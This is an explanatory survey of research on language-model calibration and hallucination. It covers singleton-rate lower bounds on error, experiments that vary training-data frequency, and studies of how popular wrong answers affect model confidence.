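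Training might still favour true statements for some other reason, perhaps because they fit together better. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matches frequencies would give 50% of its probability to the correct solution and 50% to all the wrong ones combined. When one consistent false rule generated the wrong solutions, the correct ones received between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. About half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

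Random errors did slightly worse than their frequency would predict. The correct solution received 59% against them in a model with 86 million parameters, but smaller models showed no such preference. The result depended on whether the model could learn to predict which wrong solution would appear. Krestnikov concludes that these models do not filter out false structure that is consistent or learnable, although one other false rule lost some probability for reasons he could not identify. When the consistent false rule was more frequent than the correct one, the models followed it, preferring the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the data and in 90% when it made up 80%.

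Models also split their probability between conflicting answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four models on statements that gave two different answers to the same question. GPT-2 XL assigned the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models split their probability just as evenly.

How errors are distributed therefore matters as much as how many there are. Suppose 40% of texts give the right answer and six different mistakes each appear in 10%. Greedy decoding then always gives the right answer, even though most of the texts are wrong. If the wrong texts all make the same mistake, greedy decoding always repeats that mistake instead. This can happen when writers who would otherwise make different mistakes all give the same famous name.

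### From tokens to whole answers

Real text is more complicated than the example with ten occurrences because most long passages occur only once in a training corpus, so the observed frequency of their next token is one out of one. A useful model has to treat similar passages alike and match the frequencies across them, and it has limited capacity to do so. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that the usual argument for calibration assumes that training finds the true probabilities, which real models are unlikely to be able to represent.

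They replace this assumption with a weaker one, local optimality, which requires only that no simple adjustment of the model's outputs would reduce its loss by much. They prove that a locally optimal model is close to calibrated, and that a nearly calibrated model is close to locally optimal.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this idea from single predictions to the meaning of whole answers. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss when predicting whether its leading answer is right would be 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% on all of them would reduce the loss to 0.673. This adjustment requires no new knowledge about the questions, so the model should already have learned it during training if it was easy to learn.

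Their theorem states that a model's confidence in its leading answers is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no rule of the form "when confidence is at this level, raise or lower it by that much" would reduce the loss on them. The proof relies on the log loss or another proper scoring rule, so it applies to pretraining and SFT but gives no reason to expect calibration after preference optimisation or RLVR. The experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues on base and post-trained models are broadly consistent with this.

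A language model can't apply such a rule directly, because it has no setting for its confidence in an answer. It can only change the probabilities of tokens, starting with the first. Suppose it begins its response with "Paris" 35% of the time, "Lyon" 15% of the time, and "The capital is" 50% of the time, in which case it continues with "Paris" 70% of the time and "Lyon" otherwise. The total for Paris is 70%. To bring it down to 60% while leaving everything else in proportion, the model has to make these changes:

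| Point in the response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" as the first word | 35% | 30% |
| "Lyon" as the first word | 15% | 20% |
| "The capital is" as the opening | 50% | 50% |
| "Paris" after "The capital is" | 70% | 60% |

To get the first row right, the model must count the full 70% for Paris, including the responses that reach Paris only at the end of a sentence. The theory's condition is therefore that the model must be able to predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. It does not need to identify the correct answer. The condition is plausible for a question about a capital city. It usually fails when a model works through a hard maths problem step by step, because the answer depends on reasoning it has yet to write.

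Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove that calibration is equivalent to local optimality, including for models that are only approximately calibrated. They also prove that a small additional circuit can make the required changes to a model's token probabilities if the model has access to its chance of ending up at the leading answer, both at the start and at each later point in the response. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that training will find it.

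The assumption that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused is also unproved. The theorem cited to support it applies to the best possible network of a given size, which may not be the network that training produces. The overall claim is therefore a conjecture backed by experiments. In one experiment, small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models were trained to predict each model's own spread of answers to school maths problems. Models were worse calibrated where this spread was harder for the add-ons to learn.

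Even if the conjecture is right, it allows some miscalibration related to text frequency. It covers only the leading answer, so a famous name in second place could have far too much probability. It also provides little assurance of calibration on rare subjects within a larger set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model should be calibrated on two kinds of question separately if it can also tell them apart, which is easy for trivia and maths. To be calibrated on questions about obscure people, a model would need to recognize that those people are obscure, but learning to do so would barely reduce its training loss. Correcting a confidence of 70% to 60% lowers the loss by 0.023 on each question affected, but if only one question in a thousand concerns such people, the average reduction is 0.000023.

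### Token frequency and token confidence

For single tokens, confidence rises with frequency. Parashar, Chagi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* using LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. They masked tokens in maths and reasoning data, recorded the probability LLaDA assigned to each original token, and grouped these probabilities by how often the token occurred in the data.

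| Occurrences of the token | Average probability given to it |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 0.675 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.727 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.779 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.843 |
| Over 100,000 | 0.883 |

A second diffusion model, Dream, showed the same trend. The counts come from post-training datasets, so they are only a stand-in for how often each token appeared in pretraining.

Common tokens are also easier to predict, so these figures do not show that LLaDA is overconfident about them. The most common group includes "the" and "of", which grammar often makes almost certain, while rarer words such as "kinetic" usually have more plausible alternatives. A calibrated model should be more confident where the text is more predictable. Consistent with this explanation, confidence fell furthest for rare tokens when most of the text was masked, and even rare tokens were fairly easy to recover when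 most of it was visible.

Grouping by true token would produce a gap even in a perfectly calibrated model, just as rain forecasts look too low when someone checks them only on wet days. In the example with A and B, the gap would be between 0.7 and 0.3. A test for miscalibration would take all the cases in which the model gave a rare token a probability of, say, 70%, count how often that token was correct, and do the same for common tokens.

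### Where the match with frequencies breaks down

The argument applies to text that resembles the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that large pretraining corpora are varied enough for models to behave as if they had been trained on ordinary trivia and maths questions. They would not expect this to hold for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

A model's own writing is another source of mismatch. In training, a model predicts the next token of text written by someone else, but in use it continues its own output, including its mistakes. Cao and colleagues found that base models became steadily more uncertain as they generated text, while their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. The researchers estimate that a tenfold increase in model size reduces the error by only about 11% on prose, but by half on code. They attribute the difference to the larger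 share of rare words in prose, since a model may continue poorly after producing a rare token.

Repeated passes over the data weaken the argument in another way. On the first pass, every passage is new, so the model can lower its loss only by learning patterns that carry over to new text. On later passes, it can also memorise. If a passage occurs once and continues with A, the loss on that passage is lowest when A has a probability of 1, even if similar passages continue with B three times in ten. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how the loss on new text eventually rises when training continues for many passes. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) found that repeated training increased calibration error in models that generate chemical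 formulas and DNA sequences. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue. This may explain why image classifiers are more often overconfident.

Text frequencies are also harder to learn when many continuations are plausible. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses a simplified setting in which k continuations are equally likely. The number of such cases that a model of a given size can store is proportional to 1/k, so a sentence that can end with any of 20 names needs about 20 times as much capacity as one with a single possible ending. Each case also takes longer to learn as k grows, because each continuation appears less often. Models should therefore match text frequencies least well on subjects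 such as obscure people and films, where many answers are often plausible.

Limited capacity can keep a model from learning rare facts at all. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recall details, such as a person's birthplace, from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the data, but about 80% of the details when biographies made up 40%. When the share of biographies was too low, more training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

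Gu and colleagues compare training a model with limited capacity to packing a knapsack. Each unit of capacity goes where it reduces the total loss most, and learning a fact that makes up a tiny share of the text reduces the loss very little. A fact's share of the data can therefore matter more than the number of times it appears. The share needed for a model to learn a fact falls as models grow, so the exact percentages don't apply to today's much larger models.

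A model that has not stored someone's birthplace still has to give every city a probability. If it can't distinguish between the people whose birthplaces it hasn't stored, its loss is lowest when it gives each city a probability equal to the share of similar training sentences that name it. The model then relies on frequency, as in the example of the obscure film, and greedy decoding names the most common city for all of these people.

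## Facts that appear once in training and the errors they cause

How often a model has to guess in this way depends on how many of the facts people ask about are missing from its training data. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but the facts that appear exactly once provide an estimate of how much is missing. Two theorems turn that estimate into a minimum error rate for base models.

### Estimating what the data leave out

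Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 12 of which belong to species he saw only once. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing originated and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates a 12% probability that his next bird will belong to a species he hasn't seen.

To see why, remove one of the 100 records at random. Its species is absent from the other 99 exactly when it was one of the 12 singletons, so a bird has a 12% chance of being new compared with 99 others. The next bird, compared with all 100, is almost the same case. In symbols, a species with probability p is missing from n records with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

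expected probability of something new = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

expected share of singletons = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

These two quantities differ by at most 1/n, however common or rare the species are. The estimate from a single sample can differ from its average, but only slightly if the sample is large. The results that Kalai and Vempala use imply that an estimate from a million records is within about 0.7 percentage points of the true value with 99% probability.

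For language models, facts take the place of species. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. If 1,000 statements of people's birthdays mention 50 celebrities 16 times each and 200 other people once each, the singleton rate is 20%, because those 200 people account for 20% of the statements, even though they are 80% of the people. About one in five further statements from the same source would be about someone new.

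### A minimum error rate for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to prove a lower bound on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern would allow anyone to work out. A stranger's lunch is arbitrary in this sense, but whether 17 is less than 252,395 is not. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

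where n is the number of training documents. The last term is 0.007 for a million documents. The term before it is tiny for lunches, because there are vastly more ways to be wrong than right about who ate what, where and when.

The miscalibration term compares the model's output with real text. In the simplest version, the researcher groups together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability, and then calculates

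miscalibration = ½ Σ |share of real text − share of the model's output|, over all groups

This is calibration to text, in a world where the text contains only true statements.

If 20% of fresh text states facts that were missing from the training data, a calibrated model must assign about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in that data. Almost all statements outside the training data are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

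A model could avoid these errors by only repeating its training data. All of its output would then be statements it had seen, whereas only 80% of fresh text would be. If it kept those statements in the same relative proportions, its miscalibration would be ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, and the bound would fall to zero.

Kalai and Vempala also describe a model that memorises every fact it has seen and spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over everything else. This model is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate, so the minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models in general cannot be much higher than that.

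The bound applies separately to each type of fact. If half of all posts about lunches state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Other texts usually mention books and articles many times, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest that models do so partly because they have too little capacity to store every reference. The singleton rate is therefore a minimum, and limited capacity can push the error rate well above it.

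### Why generating is at least as hard as classifying

The 2024 bound doesn't work well for birthdays because there are only 364 false dates for each true one. The third term is therefore 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the singleton rate is higher than that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a more general theorem, which they derived by comparing a language model with a classifier that sorts statements into valid ones and errors.

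A model that rarely writes falsehoods must give them low probabilities, so its probabilities can be used to detect them. If nobody can tell true statements from false ones on some subject, a calibrated model cannot avoid writing some false ones.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. The language model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V as the number of valid statements,

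error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its log loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

The factor of two comes from how the test mixes valid statements and errors. An error that the model accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. Valid statements that the model rejects have half the weight in the test that they have in real text. If δ is zero, the model generates low-probability statements as often as they occur in real text, and when V is much smaller than E, nearly all the low-probability statements it generates are errors.

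For people whose birthdays were missing from the training data, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and misclassifies the half of the test that is true. With this 50% misclassification rate, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

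For birthday questions in general, Kalai and colleagues combine this result with the Good–Turing estimate. They include prompts and allow "I don't know" as a valid response. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. Their illustration is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure leaves out the smaller terms. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million. They also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the minimum is nearly exact when there is enough data.

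The calibrated model in the proof memorises every birthday it has seen, including the singletons it saw only once, and makes all its errors on people it has never seen. Singletons matter because they indicate how many of these unseen people there are. The 20% figure assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. A quiz with as many questions about obscure people as about celebrities would produce more errors.

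The comparison with classification also covers other causes of error. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. When it completes "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it sees only "out of" and has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It therefore gets at least half of these completions wrong, however much text it trained on. Neither cause applies to country capitals. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that every capital appears repeatedly in training data and that models rarely get them wrong.

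### Wrong without being confident

These theorems explain errors but not overconfidence. The calibrated model has 0.27% confidence in any birthday it names for someone absent from its training data, and it is right 0.27% of the time. If a researcher sampled 50 responses, most would be different dates, so semantic confidence would be low.

Another model might answer "1 January" with a probability of 100% for everyone it has never seen. If birthdays are evenly spread over the year, it has the same error rate as the calibrated model but is almost as overconfident as possible. The theorem doesn't give a useful minimum error rate for this second model on these people, because its δ is close to 1.

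The confusion arises partly because a guess can sound certain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Three tries are too few to measure semantic confidence, but three different dates suggest that it was low. A user who saw only one reply would have seen a date with no sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues call such answers overconfident because of how the model presents them, whereas overconfidence in calibration depends on the model's probabilities.

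The 2025 theorem also leaves out the popularity of answers. It assumes that each correct answer is drawn at random from the possible ones, so no date or name is more common than another. Under this assumption, a fact's frequency affects whether the model has to guess, but not what it guesses. Directors and birthplaces don't fit the assumption, because some are more common answers than others. The theorem can explain why a model has to guess who directed an obscure film, but not why it names a famous director or gives that name a probability of 90%.

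### Experiments with controlled singleton rates

Miao and Kearns tested these ideas in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026), using models whose training data they controlled. They started with film facts from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts many copies and most facts few, and then sampled 10,000 statements from the resulting pool. Changing the shape of the distribution changed the singleton rate.

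One experiment used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. When such a model chooses a film's year, it sees only the genre, so it can easily get the year wrong. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

The hallucination rate was therefore about half the singleton rate. This is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns didn't try to confirm the exact formula, because the strength of the relationship varied considerably between models and datasets. In their design, models with a low singleton rate also had fewer facts to mix up, since a sample of 10,000 statements contains 10,000 different facts if all are singletons, but at most 5,000 if none are.

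Next they held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately worsened the models' calibration by giving some training examples extra weight. In some cases, counting 312 examples (about 6% of the data) one extra time halved a bigram model's hallucination rate. Repeating all the examples had no effect, because it left their proportions unchanged.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies with details such as birth dates and employers. For T5-Small, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times two-thirds of the way through training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, the largest effect they highlight, while miscalibration rose and stayed high.

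The effect was much weaker in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chat models. Repeating examples late in training made these models hallucinate more. Early repetition reduced their hallucinations by 8% to 10% but made almost no difference in the T5 models. Repeating examples both early and late didn't help any of the four models.

These hallucination rates come from free generation, where no prompt specifies whom the model should write about. Miao and Kearns think repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produces them more often and writes less often about subjects it has learned little about. The model can't switch subjects this way when a user asks about a particular person. In a separate test of direct questions, T5-Small's error rate fell slightly after the repetition began and then levelled off, while the same model without repetition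 kept improving. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that repeating facts would make a model's answers to questions more accurate.

### Do the errors depend on calibration?

The model that answers "1 January" for every stranger shows that poor calibration doesn't protect a model from error. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with a simpler condition. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that is not in its training data. Suppose there are at most K true statements in total and U statements outside the training data. If all of those U statements are equally likely to be true, each has a chance of at most K/U. Das and Srivastava prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

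hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(εU))

With a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, there is a 99% probability that at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false.

Calibration matters here only as one reason for a model to produce new statements. If fresh text contains facts that the training data lack, a calibrated model must give some probability to unseen statements, and most of these will be false. An uncalibrated model that produces new statements has the same problem. Under these assumptions, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by repeating its training data. This fits Miao and Kearns's explanation of their results, that repetition helps by keeping the model closer to facts it has already seen.

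Das and Srivastava tested their result on simple models that predict each word or item from the few before it. On biographical data from Miao and Kearns, every new statement the models produced was false, which they say is expected for data with so little structure. They also trained models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about factual errors because a text can pass for a review without being true.

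### How well the assumptions fit real models

The least realistic assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala give a counterexample. If the training data include the fact that a woman had lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, it follows that she has eaten there at some point, even if no document states this. They allow some unseen statements to be more likely than others, which weakens the bound, but the theorem does not cover facts that a model could infer with confidence.

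Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that, under the original assumptions, a model would have almost no chance of discovering anything. They add a set of plausible candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. The ratio of true to false statements among the candidates a model produces should then lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 10% to 20% chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for every four to nine errors.

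In experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, the models' proposals were checked against results published after their knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct proposals. A high singleton rate is therefore a sign that a model will generate new claims, and whether these are mostly false depends on how much structure the subject has.

The theorems also assume that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the data would only raise the error rate, so the minimum still holds. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious and say that real text might lower the minimum for other reasons, such as one document containing several facts. The singleton rate does not account for common misconceptions. A false claim that appears a thousand times does not raise the rate, even though a base model is likely to repeat the claim.

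The theorems about calibrated models set a minimum error rate only for models that match their training text, as base models roughly do. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that models keep guessing after post-training largely because benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

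Kalai and colleagues (2026) conclude that models which have learned not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated", by which they mean calibration to text. For example, an assistant might know the answers to 80% of birthday questions, give those with full confidence and say "I don't know" to the rest. If the training text always gives a date, the assistant's δ is 0.2, which cancels a singleton rate of 20% and allows an error rate of zero. The assistant is still perfectly calibrated to truth, because all the answers it gives with 100% confidence are right. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that post-training must make a model overconfident.

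## Popular wrong answers and the confidence they receive

Most evidence on whether models fall back on famous names, and how confident they are in those names, comes from comparing models' answers with counts from Wikipedia. Only a few experiments change the training data itself.

### Frequent facts are easier to recall

According to Ni and colleagues, two studies from 2023, one by Kandpal and colleagues and one by Mallen and colleagues, found that models answer more accurately when the required knowledge appears more often in text. Mallen and colleagues also built PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

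Page views show how often people look something up, which may differ from how often it appears in a model's training data. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training 12 small models on English Wikipedia alone and labelling the entities mentioned in each passage. The labels cover indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and distinguish the football team from the city when a writer calls either one "Buffalo". The researchers could therefore count the training passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer. This count tracked accuracy on PopQA better than page views or separate counts for the subject or the answer did.

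Their largest model, with a billion parameters, got 66% of questions right when the subject and answer often appeared together in its training data, but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions, most of which concern rare facts. Larger models did better on facts found in at least 100 passages and hardly better on rarer ones. But frequency didn't fully determine whether the model knew a fact. During training, it learned about 8% of the facts in the rarest group and forgot about 5% of those in the most frequent group.

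Models with more conventional training data show the same pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed six checkpoints of OLMo, a fully open model, and found that from early in pretraining, the chance of recalling a fact rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references and checked over 8,900 of them automatically. Recall followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and of the amount of training text on the topic. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families.

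Frequency predicts much less about individual questions. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) examined how much OLMo's preference for the right answer over wrong ones changed between 83 billion and 2.5 trillion training tokens. The answer's frequency was the strongest predictor tested, but it explained only about 2% of the variation that the other predictors did not explain.

All of these studies measure the frequency of the right answer, which helps predict when a model will fail. Researchers also need the frequency of wrong answers to predict which one the model will produce.

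### Falling back on general frequency

A simple calculation illustrates how a famous name can win. Suppose a model has a faint memory that points to the right director of an obscure film. It gives this memory a weight of 0.2 and gives a weight of 0.8 to how common each name is as an answer. The right director has a base rate of 0.02 and a famous one has a base rate of 0.30:

| Name | From memory | From general frequency | Total |
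|---|---|---|---|
| Right director | 0.2 × 1 = 0.200 | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.216 |
| Famous director | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.240 | 0.240 |

The famous name has a probability of 0.24 and the right director has 0.216, so greedy decoding will always produce the famous name. The gap is small, though, and a weight of 0.22 on the memory would make the right director more probable.

This guess may be calibrated. Suppose that memories this faint are genuine in one case out of five and worthless in the rest, and that the famous man directed 30% of such films. The chance that he directed this one is then 0.8 × 0.30, or 24%, which matches the model's confidence. His name is also the best guess. The confidence would be too high if the 30% overstated his share of films, for example because it came from his share of mentions in text.

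*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the competition more formally. It treats a prompt as containing cues, each of which can lead to a different answer. The pull of a cue before the model considers the rest of the prompt is

prior weight = P(cue) × P(association | cue)

with both probabilities estimated from counts in the training corpus. A cue becomes a shortcut when it has the higher prior weight even though the prompt as a whole supports a different answer.

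### Are wrong answers unusually popular?

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni and colleagues asked six models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer. All six models were overconfident on all three subjects, as these examples show:

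| Model | Films: accuracy / confidence | Songs: accuracy / confidence | Basketball: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% / 99% | 72% / 95% | 35% / 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% / 90% | 36% / 79% | 13% / 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% / 75% | 12% / 79% | 4% / 79% |

Averaging over tokens accounts for some of this gap because predictable tokens raise the average, as they do with length-normalised probability. A famous person's surname may be easier to predict from the first name, which would make confidence in famous names look higher.

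Ni and colleagues report that roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the subject, were more popular than the right answer. Chance alone would produce about 50%, since either of two performers drawn at random from the same pool is equally likely to be the more popular one. For the five other models, 48% to 64% of wrong answers on films and 44% to 60% on songs were more popular than the right answer, so many of these figures are close to chance.

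The fair baseline for how often a wrong answer is more popular than the right one is probably above 50%, because models tend to fail when the right answer is obscure. The correct performer appeared in a median of 64 language editions of Wikipedia when ChatGPT answered correctly and 31.5 when it didn't. A wrong name drawn at random from all performers would therefore be more popular than the correct one in most of these errors.

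ChatGPT's errors on films show the opposite pattern. The median wrong director appeared in 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the right one. Ni and colleagues gave a popularity of zero to names they couldn't find, so invented or misspelt names may have lowered the median. Even so, ChatGPT doesn't seem to generally substitute famous directors when it gets a film wrong.

The basketball questions give much better evidence of a pull towards popular answers. Between 69% and 79% of the other models' wrong cities were more popular than the right one. ChatGPT's median wrong city appeared in 186 language editions and the right one in 75. ChatGPT also repeated the same cities, so only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, compared with 79% of its wrong answers about directors. Naming a big city is a sensible guess, since more players come from big cities, but ChatGPT was too confident. Its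 confidence averaged 79% on these questions, and it got 35% of them right.

Wrong answers strongly linked to the question were less common. In the five other models, only 5% to 10% of wrong answers were people who appeared with the film in more Wikipedia documents than the right director did. Judging by Wikipedia, mistakes such as naming the film's producer therefore account for few of these models' errors.

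### Are models too confident in popular answers?

Ni and colleagues then looked at how confidence in wrong answers varied with three measures of popularity. They used partial rank correlations, which compare two rankings after removing the part that the other measures can explain. Across the models, the correlations for wrong answers were:

| Subject | Co-occurrence of question and answer | Popularity of the answer | Popularity of the question's subject |
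|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.18 to 0.50 | −0.11 to 0.31 | about 0.05 |
| Songs | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Basketball | −0.10 to 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

Models were more confident in a wrong director or performer when that name appeared with the film or song in more documents. This relationship disappeared on basketball. Ni and colleagues suggest that players and their birthplaces appear together too rarely for differences in the count to matter. They left the Qwen2.5 models out of the basketball results because of their low accuracy. The fame of the answer itself had a weaker and less consistent relationship with confidence. Larger models were no less affected. On films, the correlation between confidence and co-occurrence was 0.20 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.23 for the largest.

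These correlations do not by themselves show miscalibration. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in answers with many shared documents and 40% in others, and is right 80% and 40% of the time, respectively. It is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers with many shared documents still have higher confidence than its other wrong answers. Any useful clue to the right answer will produce such a correlation among the errors.

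A better test compares right and wrong answers that have similar confidence. If models were overconfident in popular answers, the wrong answers at a given confidence would be more popular than the right ones. Ni and colleagues sorted each of the five open models' answers into four equal groups by confidence and reported the figures needed for this test.

The models' confidence depended too little on co-occurrence for good calibration, which is the opposite of overtrust. On films, right answers shared an average of 10 to 16 more documents with the question than wrong answers with similar confidence. The models' most misplaced confidence was in names with little recorded connection to the film. For most of these models, the median wrong director shared no Wikipedia document with the film.

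The results for answer popularity are mixed. On films, the wrong answers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B appeared in 6 to 13 more language editions than right answers of similar confidence in seven of the eight groups, as the overtrust explanation predicts. The Qwen2.5 models showed only small differences in either direction. On basketball, right answers were more popular than wrong ones, by 14 to 43 editions on average, so at a given confidence the models were less overconfident about famous cities than about obscure ones.

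Ni and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether base models give popular answers the same confidence, or whether post-training creates or strengthens the pattern.

### Using popularity to correct confidence

Ni and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the language model's original confidence and the three measures of popularity. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

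Popularity contributed almost nothing to the fall in ECE. The same network reached 0.052 with only the original confidence as input. Isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy, reached 0.038 without popularity data. Because these models were so overconfident, nearly any correction fitted to questions with known answers would have greatly improved their calibration.

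Popularity did improve the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding the co-occurrence count raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877 and the share of answers that the network correctly labelled as right or wrong from 77% to 83%. The gain makes sense given that wrong answers shared fewer documents with the question than right answers of similar confidence did.

Some of the benefit carried over to new settings. When the researchers fitted the network to one model and tested it on another, co-occurrence raised AUROC from 0.830 to 0.861. When they moved between subjects, such as from films to songs, AUROC rose only from 0.828 to 0.845, and ECE became slightly worse. The method also requires a corpus for the counts. When the models estimated the popularity measures themselves, the share of correct labels reached 79%, compared with 84% with all three external measures.

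### Multiple-choice tests with famous wrong options

Free answers make it hard to separate the fame of a wrong name from the difficulty of the question. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept the question and right answer fixed and changed only the wrong options. For each of 12,210 questions, GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers. The researchers chose three of these according to Wikipedia page views, in six different ways, to build a benchmark called PopMCQ. They tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and took the most probable letter as each model's answer. They also tested a correction called PopDebias. Average accuracy over the 22 models and four source datasets was:

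| Setting | Wrong options | Accuracy | With PopDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Gradient | Three of decreasing popularity, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| Direct contest | The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.1% | 55.9% |
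| Reverse control | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| None of the above | The most popular and two of the least popular; "None of the above" is right | 14.5% | 25.9% |

Accuracy rose slightly in the popular trap, whereas it should have fallen if models simply preferred famous names. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong options may have little to do with the question, making them easier to rule out than randomly selected ones.

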